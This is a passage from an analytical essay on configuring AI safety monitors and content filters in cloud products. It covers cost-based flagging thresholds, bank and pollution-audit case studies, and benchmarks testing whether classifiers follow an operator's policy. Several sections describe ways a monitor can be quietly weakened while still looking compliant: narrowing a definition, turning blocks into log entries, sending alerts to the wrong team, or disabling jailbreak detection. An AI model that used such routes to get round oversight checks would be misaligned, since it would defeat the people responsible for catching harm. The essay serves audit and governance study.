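Programmers can also override a model's usual filter for a single request. This resembles Google's rule that the lowest-level setting takes precedence, except that switching off the main filters still requires Microsoft's approval.

Microsoft's choice of which settings to fix in place is debatable. According to *Configure content filters*, any customer can turn off jailbreak detection, although people use jailbreaks to get the content that the protected filters block. The Copilot Chat exemption discussed earlier does roughly the opposite, lifting content filters for selected staff but leaving the defences against prompt injection on. In *INFO*, a blog post about the Copilot setting, kurtsh (2026) includes medical staff among the people it is for. So a hospital can decide which doctors may discuss disturbing material in Copilot, but it needs Microsoft's approval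 to turn off the same kind of filter in an application it builds on Azure.

An approval process is supposed to separate customers with a good reason and good controls from everyone else. In the thread that Müller started about psychiatric notes, the moderator from Microsoft's external staff listed what the company generally looks for in clinical cases, including verified identities for clinicians, records of who opened which files, patients' consent and secure storage. These conditions are sensible because they reduce the harm that an unfiltered model could do. But the word "Unmanaged" in Microsoft's refusal to Bell describes his startup's commercial relationship with Microsoft, not how well the startup protects pupils' data.

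The moderator also suggested that Müller begin each note with a label saying it came from an authenticated psychiatrist. A label might help a classifier understand the text, but anyone could type it, so it can't replace verifying who the customer is.

### Who is above the floor

The three products look alike to an engineer who wants a weaker filter, since someone higher up can refuse in each of them. They differ considerably in who that person works for:

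| | Model Armor | Bedrock | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the floor | The customer's head office | The customer's head office | Microsoft |
| When settings conflict | The lowest level wins | The strictest setting wins | The agent's or request's setting wins, within Microsoft's limits |
| Who can lower the floor | Head office, or a project with permission | Head office | Microsoft, by approving the customer |

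Google and Amazon designed their floors to restrain a customer's staff. An earlier version of Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings* said that floors help security chiefs prevent developers, meaning the customer's own programmers, from "compromising security standards". This is useful in a hospital group with 40 software teams, where a hurried programmer might weaken a filter to make an error message disappear. Such accidents may well be more common than deliberate misuse.

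But these floors don't restrain the company itself. If Fernway's management decided that crisis messages were bad for retention, it could lower the organisation's floor in Model Armor or detach its policy in Bedrock. In a five-person startup, the same person might write the floor, the template and the chatbot's instructions. An auditor told that Fernway had an "enforced" guardrail would still need to find out who could remove it.

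Azure's limit binds the company, but only in Azure's four content categories. Google also has a few protections that customers can't remove, including Gemini's always-on filters. *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, a guide from the testing-tool company Promptfoo, reports that Model Armor's filter for child abuse material is always active too. Customers control everything else in Model Armor.

An outside party could use the same machinery. A developer could put its own guardrail above the management account, and each customer's guardrails could add to it without weakening it. A regulator could require the developer to include a particular category in that guardrail. Neither change would need new filtering technology, but the head office would have to give up the power to remove the top layer. The arrangement also fails if the operator runs its own copy of a model.

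### When stricter is more dangerous

The truth table always lets the operator add an extra block, even though both blocking and permitting can hurt someone.

Suppose Fernway runs its chatbot on Azure and sets its self-harm filter to the strictest level. A user types, "I keep thinking it would be easier not to wake up," and the filter blocks the message before it reaches the model. Azure then returns error code 400 and a description of the rule that triggered it, according to Microsoft's developer documentation. It doesn't offer comfort or a phone number, so unless Fernway has written software to turn the error into a crisis message, the user sees only a technical error.

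Elhanafy had a version of this problem with his self-harm agent. He set the filter to block as little as he could and instructed the agent to call a tool when it detected a crisis. Sometimes the agent did not call the tool, and sometimes its run stopped before it finished. The model may have caused the first failure, but the forum post at least shows how a safety filter can interfere with a safety feature. Annotating content without blocking it would suit such an agent much better, since the annotation could trigger the crisis response and let the conversation continue. Microsoft's current guide offers annotation for models but not for agents.

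Blocking replies can be just as bad. A strict filter may block a message that says "If you're thinking about suicide, call 988" because it mentions suicide. Llama Guard's original definition of self-harm, by contrast, treated a supportive reply without health resources as a violation. An operator that enforced both rules could block a supportive reply whether or not it included the phone number.

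Workplaces have a similar problem. Say an employer gives warehouse staff an assistant for questions about company procedures and sets its sexual content and hate filters to the strictest level. A worker writes, "My supervisor keeps touching me and calling me names. How do I report him?" Her complaint describes harassment, and a full account would have to repeat the words he used, so the filter might well block it, even though the employer may not have intended that.

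An employer might deliberately use Bedrock, which lets companies define forbidden topics, to block discussion of pay disputes, trade unions or complaints about managers. A minimum level of strictness would not prevent this, because every new topic makes the guardrail stricter. Stricter settings can also do harm without blocking anything. With a lower threshold for flagging, a supervisor who receives flagged messages will see more of their staff's private complaints, perhaps including some about themselves.

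### Adding a ceiling

A floor therefore needs a ceiling, a limit on how strict the operator may be. One version is a short list of protected content that the operator can't block. Let $H$ mean that the higher party's rule blocks a message, $O$ that the operator's rule blocks it, and $P$ that the message is protected. With $\lor$ for "or", $\land$ for "and" and $\lnot$ for "not", the rule becomes:

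$$\text{blocked} = H \lor (O \land \lnot P)$$

This changes the outcome only when the higher party allows a message and the operator blocks it. If the message is protected, it now gets through. The operator can still block any unprotected message, and the floor still applies to everyone.

Something has to recognise protected content, though, and a classifier will make its own mistakes. People would also try to disguise other requests as crises or complaints to get them past the operator's filter. It would be safer to protect a few kinds of reply, such as a crisis number or the address of an office that handles harassment complaints, than to let through every request that mentions suicide or harassment.

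Another version leaves the operator free to block but regulates what the user sees afterwards. Fernway could end any conversation it liked, provided that it gave a suicidal user a crisis number. SB 243 already comes close to this, because it requires a referral however strict the monitor is. The employer could keep its assistant away from personal disputes if it told the worker where to complain when the assistant refused. This version requires less agreement about which conversations an operator must permit, and it's probably easier to inspect.

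Operators have a fair objection to ceilings. A bank may want an assistant that discusses only banking, and few people would be worse off if it declined to talk about trade unions. Fernway has a weaker claim because it invites users to confide in its chatbot late at night. The employer's claim may also be weaker, if it has told staff to bring every workplace question to the assistant. A ceiling should cover the subjects for which an operator has encouraged people to depend on its product, plus emergencies that could come up anywhere.

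A limit on false alarms, such as the rule discussed earlier that a monitor may flag at most 5 percent of harmless messages, also acts as a ceiling, but it is too broad on its own. If complaints about managers made up 0.5 percent of the harmless messages at the warehouse, the employer could block all of them and stay far below the limit. A test would need separate sets of complaints and crisis messages, each with its own limit.

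The three products have floors but no such ceiling. A careful employer's head office might write one for its staff, but an employer that wants to suppress complaints won't set a rule against doing so. To restrain the company, the ceiling, like the floor, has to come from outside it.

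## Does tuning a monitor subordinate it to whoever tunes it?

Floors and ceilings still leave the operator a range of permitted settings, and choosing one of them isn't misconduct. A clinic that exempts psychiatrists' risk assessments has adjusted its monitor and made it more accurate. Fernway could use the same text box to stop its monitor from flagging users who say they would rather not wake up. That would subordinate the monitor to Fernway, the company it is supposed to check, because it would catch only what Fernway wants caught.

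Each company edited a single sentence, so a list of edits won't show how the two cases differ. Each company's costs are more informative, because they predict which way it will want to move the settings.

### The right threshold and the operator's threshold

A monitor with calibrated scores should flag a message once the probability $p$ of a violation exceeds the cost-based threshold derived earlier. If $C_{FP}$ is the cost of a false flag and $C_{FN}$ the cost of a miss (the earlier $a$ and $b$ under their usual names), the rule is:

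$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

The usual source for this rule is *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001). A worked example from scikit-learn, a machine learning library, adds that the rule needs a calibrated model and plentiful, representative data. The rule is also easy to misapply. For costs of 1 and 5, the example gives a threshold of 1/5, the ratio of the costs, but the formula gives 1/6. That error is harmless, but with equal costs the same shortcut would give a threshold of 1, and the monitor would never flag anything.

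Suppose a false flag costs 1 and a miss costs 99. The right threshold is $1/(1+99)$, or 0.01. An operator that bears the whole cost of a false flag but only 4 of the 99 will prefer $1/(1+4)$, or 0.20. Now take 10,000 messages that each have a 5 percent chance of being a violation. The 0.01 threshold flags them all, and the 0.20 threshold flags none:

| | Threshold 0.01 | Threshold 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
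| Harmless messages flagged | 9,500 | 0 |
| Violations missed | 0 | 500 |
| Cost to the operator | 9,500 | 2,000 |
| Cost to everyone else | 0 | 47,500 |
| Total cost | 9,500 | 49,500 |

The operator saves 7,500 by missing about 500 violations, and other people lose 47,500.

The same reasoning works for any party. If someone bears a share $u$ of the cost of false flags and a share $v$ of the cost of misses, their preferred threshold $t$ satisfies

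$$\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{u}{v} \times \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FN}}$$

Only the ratio of the two shares affects the threshold. A party that bore 1 percent of the harm from each kind of mistake would still choose the correct threshold, 0.01, although it might not put much work into the choice. So whoever sets the threshold can have a stake in the outcome, but they need to bear the same share of the harm from both kinds of mistake. Fernway bears a far larger share of the harm from needless interruptions than from missed crises.

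### Developers lean the other way

A developer whose monitor misses a request for help with a weapon can expect lawsuits and bad publicity. When the monitor blocks a biology student's homework, the student and the operator bear most of the harm. If the developer bears all 99 units of harm from a miss but only 0.1 units from a false flag, it will prefer a probability threshold of about 0.001.

Another 10,000 messages each have a 0.5 percent chance of being a violation. Letting them all through would miss 50 violations, for a total loss of 4,950. Flagging them all would catch those 50 but stop 9,950 harmless messages, for a total loss of 9,950. The developer will still flag them all, because its share of that loss is only 995. As its share of the loss from false flags approaches zero, so does its threshold.

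With these costs, the operator's bias does more damage per message. Letting through a message with a probability just under 0.20 adds an avoidable expected cost of about 19, while the developer's excess strictness adds at most about 0.9 per message. But the developer's bias can affect many more people, because most traffic is very probably harmless.

At launch, the biology block on Fable 5 covered nearly the whole subject. By this calculation, a developer that feels misses more than false flags would set a block that strict. So would one that fully bore the losses from both and believed that a miss could kill a great many people. When $C_{FN}$ is a million times $C_{FP}$, the right threshold is about one in a million. We therefore can't tell from strictness alone whether a developer has ignored its customers' losses. Evidence about how it estimated $C_{FN}$ would help more.

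### Changes that leave the threshold alone

An operator can keep the threshold at an agreed 0.01 and still stop the monitor from flagging text it was meant to catch. Suppose Fernway narrows its self-harm definition from "a wish to die" to "a plan to die". The score now estimates the probability of a plan, so the score for the sentence about not waking up might fall from 0.20 to 0.005, which is below the threshold. An auditor who checked only the threshold would approve the configuration.

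Fernway could also keep the definition and change the action from showing a crisis message to writing a log entry. Its monthly count of detections would stay the same, though no user would receive help. Or it could send alerts to the team responsible for keeping users in conversation instead of to a clinical adviser. That team might read every alert and close most of them, and its records would make the review look diligent.

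Retraining is a more technical route. Elkan proves that changing the proportion of harmless examples in the training data can, in theory, have the same effect as changing the threshold. A developer could therefore make a monitor more lenient while leaving the threshold at 0.5. But Elkan also argues that rebalancing the data has little effect with some standard learning methods, so retraining is less dependable than editing a definition.

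Small losses at each step also compound. Suppose Fernway's monitor covers 90 percent of conversations, its definition includes 90 percent of the crises in them, and the threshold catches 90 percent of those. Ninety percent of the flags produce a crisis message, and staff review 90 percent of these cases. Staff then review only $0.9^5$, or 59 percent, of all crises. If a different team runs each step, every team can report 90 percent, and perhaps nobody will calculate the overall rate.

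None of these changes proves bad intent. Logging an action may be better than blocking it while a company tests a new rule, and a narrower definition may remove many false alarms. The changes become a problem when the people who could object don't find out about them.

### The right to decide and the power to decide

A contract might require the developer to approve each change to Fernway's policy. Whether the developer would then control the policy depends on how much it knows about the changes. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a board of directors but limited control over what it does.

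Their model has a superior with formal authority and a subordinate who proposes projects. Each can put effort into learning which projects are good. The superior succeeds with probability $E$ and the subordinate with probability $e$. A superior who has learned enough picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his own favourite, and she approves it because choosing blindly could turn out worse. If neither knows anything, nothing happens. The chances are:

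$$\text{her choice: } E \qquad \text{his choice: } (1-E)\,e \qquad \text{no project: } (1-E)(1-e)$$

Suppose a developer properly investigates 10 percent of the policy changes that reach it, and operators understand 90 percent of the changes they make. The developer then decides 10 percent of cases according to its preferences, and the operators decide 90 percent of the rest, or 81 percent of all cases, according to theirs, even though the developer could have refused every change.

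Aghion and Tirole describe several conditions that give a subordinate more real authority, and AI monitors meet most of them. One is overload, since a developer with thousands of customers can't study each one's users. Another is urgency, as when an operator asks for a looser filter because its service is failing that evening. Having several superiors can also give a subordinate more authority, because each superior gains only part of the benefit of stepping in. Fernway answers to its developer and to the authorities in New York and California, and any of them might leave the inspection to the others.

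In this model, closer supervision weakens the subordinate's incentive to learn. If his preferred project is worth $b$ to him, learning about it is worth only $(1-E)b$, because with probability $E$ the superior is informed and overrules him. A clinic that expected its developer to rewrite half its exemptions would have less reason to research them carefully. The developer would gain control but receive worse proposals, which matters because the clinic knows its patients best.

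The model fits monitors badly in one respect. Aghion and Tirole assume that the subordinate's favourite project still does the superior some good, so it makes sense to approve it without investigation. But the operator's favourite threshold in the earlier example made everyone 40,000 worse off in total. A reviewer who has no time to examine a looser setting should therefore keep the old one, or approve the change for only a week or two.

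Operators can make that review easier. Aghion and Tirole call information "hard" if the other party can verify it at once, and "soft" if it amounts to a suggestion. Fernway's claim that crisis messages annoy its users is soft. A file of 500 labelled messages that the developer can run through the old and new policies is much harder information, provided Fernway didn't choose the messages to suit its case.

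### What happened when plants stopped choosing their auditors

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board, a state regulator in western India, had the formal authority to close a plant, have its electricity cut off, or withdraw an auditor's certificate. But the plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The board thought the auditors' reports so unreliable that it mostly gave them a token review.

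Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the board's cooperation. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They assigned about half at random to new audit rules for 2009 and 2010:

| | Usual rules, 240 plants | New rules, 233 plants |
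|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid the auditor | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat measurements | None until a survey late in the second year | 20 percent of readings, chosen at random |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees |

An honest audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, well above the usual price, so many auditors were presumably inventing at least some of their readings.

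The repeat measurements support that suspicion. Engineering colleges visited plants unannounced and measured the same pollutants in the same places. Under the usual rules, 29 percent of auditors' readings falsely showed a pollutant within the legal limit. For particles in chimney smoke, auditors reported 7 percent of plants over the limit, while the colleges found 59 percent. Auditors placed 73 percent of plants in the narrow band just below the limit, where a reading passes without looking suspiciously good, but 19 percent of the colleges' readings fell there.

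The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time also reported more honestly at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement didn't come simply from better auditors joining the scheme.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, but nearly all of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. A few extreme readings at plants under the usual rules also increased the estimated fall. When the researchers capped the highest 1 percent of readings, the estimate shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they give good reasons for thinking the extreme readings were genuine.

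In the experiment, the same firms produced different reports depending on who hired, paid and checked them. This is some evidence about the people around a monitor, but it can't be used to predict how the monitor itself will behave, because a classifier has no fee to lose. A company that sells monitors to operators could gain business from a reputation for leniency, and so could an auditor whom Fernway hires to inspect its settings.

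Repeat measurement should be easier for AI monitors than it was in Gujarat, where the colleges typically arrived ten days after the auditor and a plant's emissions might have changed by then. An inspector can run exactly the same message through a second monitor. But two clinicians may disagree about whether a sentence expresses a wish to die, while a laboratory can measure smoke particles objectively. Random assignment suits a monitor's auditors better than the monitor itself, because a clinic and a game studio need different policies.

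Duflo and colleagues introduced the new rules as a package, so we can't tell which of them caused the improvement. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but they didn't randomise its timing. They expected each rule's effect to depend on the others. Spot checks, for instance, help less if lenient auditors still win more customers. A regulator that let Fernway keep choosing its auditor and added only spot checks shouldn't expect an 80 percent improvement.

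The plants also couldn't change the limit, which for particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. They could only influence the readings. Fernway, by contrast, may write both the definition of a crisis and the rule for counting one, so an honest auditor could confirm that its monitor follows its policy even if the policy is bad.

### U.S. Bank's quota of alerts

American banks must monitor for suspicious transactions and report them to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. They configure the monitoring software themselves, and each alert takes up an investigator's time. U.S. Bank, then the fifth largest bank in the country, chose its settings to fit the size of its staff. The account below comes mainly from FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank's parent company accepted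 as accurate.

One of the bank's tools scored every transaction by how unusual it was for the customer. In 2004, on the software vendor's recommendation, the bank set this tool to produce a fixed number of alerts each month instead of flagging every transaction above a certain score. The bank grew over the next five years but reduced the quota from 1,500 alerts to 500. A second tool applied 22 rules, and the bank capped the six that produced the most alerts. As late as 2012, the bank had only about 30 investigators for more than $340 billion in assets.

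Staff tested the caps by investigating a sample of the items just outside them. By October 2009 they had examined 47, and 17 of those (36 percent) led to a report of suspicious activity, though the memo to management gave the rate as 26 percent. According to FinCEN, staff concluded in November 2011 that an average of 50 percent of the items tested over the previous year had led to a report. The U.S. Department of Justice gives a range of 30 to 80 percent for the four rules tested.

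The threshold formula shows what those rates implied about the bank's priorities. Ignoring an item with probability $p$ makes sense only if

$$\frac{C_{FN}}{C_{FP}} \leq \frac{1-p}{p}$$

A 50 percent threshold makes sense only if a missed report is no worse than a wasted investigation, and an 80 percent threshold only if it is at most a quarter as bad. The bank would have struggled to defend either threshold to a regulator, even though a report records a suspicion rather than a proven crime.

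Members of the committee that set the limits wanted to loosen them and investigate more, but the bank stopped the tests in April 2012. The reason given in the minutes was that most of the suspicious customers would eventually exceed the limits anyway, although fewer than half did in the small sample used for the analysis. The employee who wrote the minutes left out the main reason, which was that the tests kept finding suspicious activity that the bank didn't have the staff to investigate.

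A new head of anti-money-laundering work arrived that summer and ordered an end to the monthly quota. In February 2013 the bank replaced it with a score threshold, but staff had picked the threshold to reproduce the old quota, and the tool went on producing about 500 alerts a month. Anyone who inspected the configuration file would have seen a threshold instead of a cap.

The bank also suppressed repeat alerts. Once a rule's search had flagged an account, the account couldn't trigger a new alert for 90 days, even if its activity became more suspicious. A limited review of three of the searches found that this had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating. Fernway might want a similar rule to avoid pestering users with crisis messages, but it would then miss a user who was flagged for sadness on Monday and had a suicide plan by Friday.

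Even an alert that got through could reach someone with a reason to ignore it. In April 2011 the software flagged cash withdrawals from an account associated with the brother of Scott Tucker, a payday lender. Tucker was one of the bank's two biggest customers in Kansas City and laundered the proceeds of illegal loans through it. An analyst sent questions about the withdrawals to the local branch, where an employee replied that he was "hesitant to contact this customer due to the valuable relationship". The analyst closed the alert without filing a report, which a lower threshold would not have prevented.

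The bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), had full formal authority throughout, and had received documents that mentioned monthly alert targets and test results. But managers didn't disclose that staffing determined the caps, even when examiners asked how they managed alerts. When the OCC recommended an independent check of the software, the employee who ran the software wrote the check himself and asked a colleague to sign it, assuring the colleague that he was "not making any representation that you are validating anything". The OCC began to uncover the caps in 2014, after it assigned an examiner who had previously worked at the bank. This fits Aghion and Tirole's argument, since the regulator's power became useful once it had somebody who knew where to look.

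That year an outside consultant examined 68 accounts that the caps had excluded and found 26 suspicious or potentially so. The bank later reviewed old transactions, mostly in six-month blocks, which produced 24,179 new alerts and 2,121 late reports, covering about $719 million. FinCEN traces 1,528 of the late reports to suppressed alerts. The reviews produced roughly one report for every 11 alerts, far below the rate in the bank's own tests. But the reviews also covered failures other than the caps, and the tests had sampled only items right next to the limit, so the 50 percent figure shouldn't be extended to everything the bank ignored.

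In February 2018, FinCEN assessed a penalty of $185 million, the OCC (2018) imposed one of $75 million, and the parent company, U.S. Bancorp, agreed to forfeit $528 million to the Department of Justice. These sums overlap. According to a filing by U.S. Bancorp (2018), FinCEN accepted $70 million plus payment of the forfeiture, and the forfeiture gave credit for the OCC's penalty. The three agreements together therefore cost about $598 million. FinCEN later imposed a personal penalty of $450,000 on Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer. A personal penalty affects someone with real authority over the settings, who might otherwise disregard a corporate fine because the company pays it.

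The case shows how a company can subordinate its own monitor, but not how often companies do it. Enforcement documents describe only banks that failed and got caught, so they leave out banks that tuned their software carefully and any that hid their caps successfully. The Gujarat experiment is better evidence of frequency because it covered nearly every eligible plant in two regions, though only for one kind of audit in one Indian state.

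### Telling adjustment from subordination

These cases suggest several questions that an outsider could ask about a change to a monitor. U.S. Bank gives a fairly clear answer to each:

| Question | Likely adjustment | Likely subordination | U.S. Bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| What costs does the setting imply? | Costs that outsiders could accept | A miss hardly matters | A missed report was no worse than a wasted investigation |
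| What lies just below the threshold? | About as many violations as the threshold predicts | Many more | Half the sampled items led to reports |
| What follows a bad test result? | The company changes the setting or explains why not | The setting stays and the test ends | The bank ended the test |
| Who knows about the change? | Someone who bears the cost of misses, or represents those who do | Only people who benefit from fewer alerts | Managers kept the reason from the regulator |

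When scores are calibrated, a threshold $t$ implies that a miss is $(1-t)/t$ times as bad as a false flag. An auditor could tell Fernway that by setting its threshold at 0.20, it treats a missed suicidal message as four times as bad as an unnecessary hotline number, and ask whether it would put that in writing. The company would then have to justify its choice, and it might have a good reason, perhaps that its users stop confiding in the chatbot after several needless warnings.

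If the scores are calibrated, an inspector can also estimate how many violations to expect below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.01, about 1 percent of the messages just below it should be violations. If the inspector reads 500 of them and finds 25 violations instead of about 5, the score is badly wrong or the policy has changed without anyone resetting the threshold. The inspector has to judge these messages by a definition that Fernway didn't write. Otherwise, a narrow definition will hide the misses again.

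The direction of a company's changes is a weaker clue. An operator that loosens its monitor ten times and never tightens it may be serving itself, or it may have started from a very strict policy, as OpenAI often does after a launch. Comparing how quickly the company corrects each kind of mistake reveals more. If Fernway fixes a false alarm in two days and a miss in two months, it probably cares much more about avoiding interruptions than about catching crises.

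Operators with few staff can't investigate every alert. If one person can read 50 alerts a day, it makes sense to read the 50 with the highest scores and let the workload set the threshold. This is legitimate if the company samples the alerts it leaves unread, reports the results to someone outside the team, and hires more people when the results are bad. U.S. Bank had the samples and the money to hire more people. Limited staff is also often a weaker excuse for AI monitors, because showing a user a crisis line number needs no investigator, and a second model can sort alerts before a person reads them.

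An operator can answer these questions and still keep its settings. The clinic could keep its exemption for psychiatrists' notes, tell the developer about it, and let an outside clinician read a sample of what the monitor no longer flags. If the sample contained only ordinary records, the clinic would have tuned its monitor without subordinating it. Developers should answer the same questions about their own thresholds, using a sample of blocked requests instead of unflagged records.

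Detecting the less visible routes requires a test of the whole process. An inspector could open ordinary accounts with Fernway, send messages that express a crisis in different ways, and record whether a crisis number appears and who receives the alert. Without access to any configuration file, this would show whether a definition had been narrowed, a block had been replaced with a log entry, or an alert had gone to the wrong team. Some messages should reflect badly on the company, such as a user's complaint that the chatbot discouraged her from calling a crisis line. The inspector would have to vary the accounts and keep the messages secret, because a company that recognised the test might treat those users better than everyone else.

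## Do classifiers follow the policy they are given?

An inspector who tests Fernway from ordinary accounts might find that the monitor behaves exactly as it did before the company edited its self-harm policy, though nobody planned this. A classifier learns from thousands or even millions of labelled examples before an operator writes any policy text. If those examples affect its decisions more than the operator's text does, whoever chose and labelled them still sets the policy the monitor follows.

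*SingGuard* attributes the problem to a shortcut. Suppose every picture of a rifle in the training data is labeled "unsafe". A classifier can get all of them right by linking rifles to that label, without using the rule about weapons that comes with each picture. If a hunting magazine later edits the rule to permit rifles, the edit will have little effect on the verdict. To detect this shortcut, a tester has to keep the content the same, change the policy and see whether the verdict changes.

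### One image under two rules

In *PolicyShiftGuard*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) built such a test with images. Their PolicyShiftBench pairs each of its 265 images with seven or eight sets of rules, which gives 2,000 test cases. Three vision models recorded facts about each image, such as whether it shows nudity or a medical setting, and the benchmark used the majority answer. A small program for each policy then turned these facts into "block" or "pass", so the correct answer for an image changes only when the rules do.

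Take a textbook photograph that shows how to examine a breast for lumps. One policy in the benchmark permits nudity in medical or educational contexts, while another, for family services, blocks all nudity. A monitor could respond in several ways:

| Monitor | Medical policy (should pass) | Family policy (should block) | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the policy | Pass | Block | Right |
| Blocks all nudity | Block | Block | Wrong |
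| Passes all medical images | Pass | Pass | Wrong |

Suppose a tester runs 100 such photographs under both policies, making 200 cases. The monitor that blocks all nudity catches every violation, and half of its blocks are correct. Its F1 score, which combines those two rates, is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} \approx 0.67$$

That looks mediocre rather than broken, but the monitor hasn't got both answers right in any pair. An ordinary benchmark can hide the failure even better. If 900 of 1,000 cases have the same answer under any sensible policy, and the other 100 form 50 flipped pairs, a monitor that ignores the policy can reach 95 percent accuracy.

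Song and colleagues therefore count a pair only when both answers are right. Random guessing would get 25 percent of pairs right. GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a specialised safety model, had an average F1 of 59.2, which looks respectable, but a pair score of 3.2. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 19.6 and a pair score of 1.6. Scores this far below 25 percent mean that these monitors nearly always gave the same answer under both policies.

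Pair scores varied widely among general-purpose models, with Gemini 3 Flash at 50.6, GPT-5.4 at 45.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 18.8. The researchers' own PolicyShiftGuard-7B scored highest, at 72.1, and reached 70.4 on policies held out of its training. They trained it on matched pairs and penalised it unless the blocking rule produced a clearly higher "unsafe" score than the permitting rule. Without that penalty, its average F1 fell from 76.9 to 59.2. These results suggest that classifiers can learn to follow a policy but need to be trained to do so.

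### Rules about refunds and representatives

Llama Guard, released in 2023, has an editable category list, but *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) reports that such edits had limited success with rules unrelated to toxic content. Businesses write many such rules. For example, a business may want a rule about refunds, which no standard list of harms includes. A tribunal held Air Canada responsible for refunds that its chatbot had offered by mistake.

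Hoover and colleagues created DynaBench to test such rules. It contains 543 conversations between users and chatbots, each with a policy of 1 to 91 rules. None of these rules appears in the accompanying training data. One kind of rule requires connecting a customer to a human agent after the fourth use of the word "representative", but not before. Some policies permit content that a safety filter usually blocks, such as anatomical terms in a medical service.

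Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, two older monitors with fixed categories, did well on familiar harms but badly on DynaBench. Llama Guard 3 averaged an F1 of 72.1 on six ordinary safety benchmarks but scored 13.1 on DynaBench, and WildGuard dropped from 80.0 to 20.9. DynaGuard-8B, trained on 40,000 varied policies as well as ordinary safety data, averaged 81.1 on the safety benchmarks and scored 73.1 on DynaBench.

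The comparison is somewhat unfair to Llama Guard, because the researchers put all of an operator's rules into one extra category called "Policy Violations". Llama Guard might have scored higher with a separate category for each rule. DynaGuard's 73.1 is only about 7 points above the 66 that a monitor would score by flagging every conversation, since about half the conversations contain violations.

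*AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) later ran the same test on Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, with the policy in its prompt. The monitor still used its own fixed categories. It caught 6 of the 267 violations and raised no false alarms. An operator that judged the monitor by complaints about wrongful blocks would not have noticed the 261 violations it missed.

### Asking for more or less strictness

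A written instruction or a threshold can make a monitor stricter. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both on FlexBench, a benchmark of 2,000 user prompts and 2,000 chatbot responses, all in English. A model drafted labels placing each item in one of five tiers, from benign to extreme, and human annotators checked and corrected them. Under the strict standard, a monitor should flag everything except benign items. The moderate standard also allows the "low" tier, and the loose standard also allows the "moderate" tier.

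The researchers tuned a separate threshold for each monitor under each standard, using a few hundred extra examples. They gave GPT-5 written criteria instead. The first row of this table, which follows from the benchmark's mix of tiers, shows what a monitor would score by flagging every prompt:

| F1 on user prompts | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging everything | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |
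| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.7 | 54.0 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 |
| GPT-5 | 71.0 | 77.6 | 71.3 |
| FlexGuard | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 |

Qwen3Guard's F1 falls from 83.0 under the strict standard to 67.1 under the loose one, which Ding and colleagues treat as a sign of brittleness. Part of the fall occurs because half the prompts are violations under the strict standard but only a quarter are under the loose one, and a high F1 is harder to reach when violations are rarer. The gap between Qwen3Guard and the researchers' own FlexGuard is better evidence, because both are tested on the same mix of prompts. It grows from 1 point under the strict standard to 11 under the loose one.

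A plausible reason is that most monitors are trained only on "safe" or "unsafe" labels, so their scores, like those of Google's adjustable filters, reflect the probability of a violation and not its severity. If an operator raised the threshold to 0.90 to allow mild insults, the monitor might still block an obvious mild insult scored 0.98 and allow a veiled threat scored 0.70. FlexGuard was instead trained to rate the severity of each item from 0 to 100.

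Llama Guard 3's strict result is exactly the score for flagging every prompt, so the tuned threshold probably flagged them all. An operator who tuned it for strictness in the same way could end up with a monitor that blocks everything.

FlexGuard had an advantage because it was trained on scores based on the same kind of five-tier scale as the benchmark's. Even so, the results suggest that an operator who sets the threshold may control much less than it seems, because the training labels determine how the classifier ranks messages and the operator chooses only the cutoff.

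### Training data as a hidden policy

Hoover and colleagues ran the most direct test of how much the training data matters. They took one small general-purpose model, Qwen3-4B, and trained copies of it by the same method on different data. They then tested the copies on WildGuard's test set, which covers familiar harms, and on DynaBench:

| Training data | F1 on WildGuard | F1 on DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
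| No extra training | 41.0 | 26.7 |
| Ordinary safety data | 79.6 | 33.3 |
| DynaBench's varied policies | 68.0 | 75.4 |
| Half of each | 77.2 | 66.7 |

The copies received the same policies at test time, but their DynaBench scores ranged from 33.3 to 75.4 depending on their training data. A developer chooses that data before any operator uses the model. The choice involves a trade-off, since the copy that was best at unfamiliar rules was noticeably worse at familiar harms. A developer that cares mostly about familiar harms could reasonably choose the safety data, but its customers' own rules would then have little effect.

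Training on varied policies doesn't remove the problem. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) took texts that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, so the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B changed its verdict correctly 64 percent of the time, or 82 percent when it reasoned step by step first. The specialist model, DynaGuard-8B, did so only 36 percent of the time. When the researchers removed the entire policy, all three models mostly answered "safe".

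DynaGuard therefore reacts to whether there is a policy, but often not to which rules are in it. An operator who tested it by deleting the whole policy would see the flags stop and wrongly conclude that the monitor followed the text. The operator would learn much more by deleting one rule at a time.

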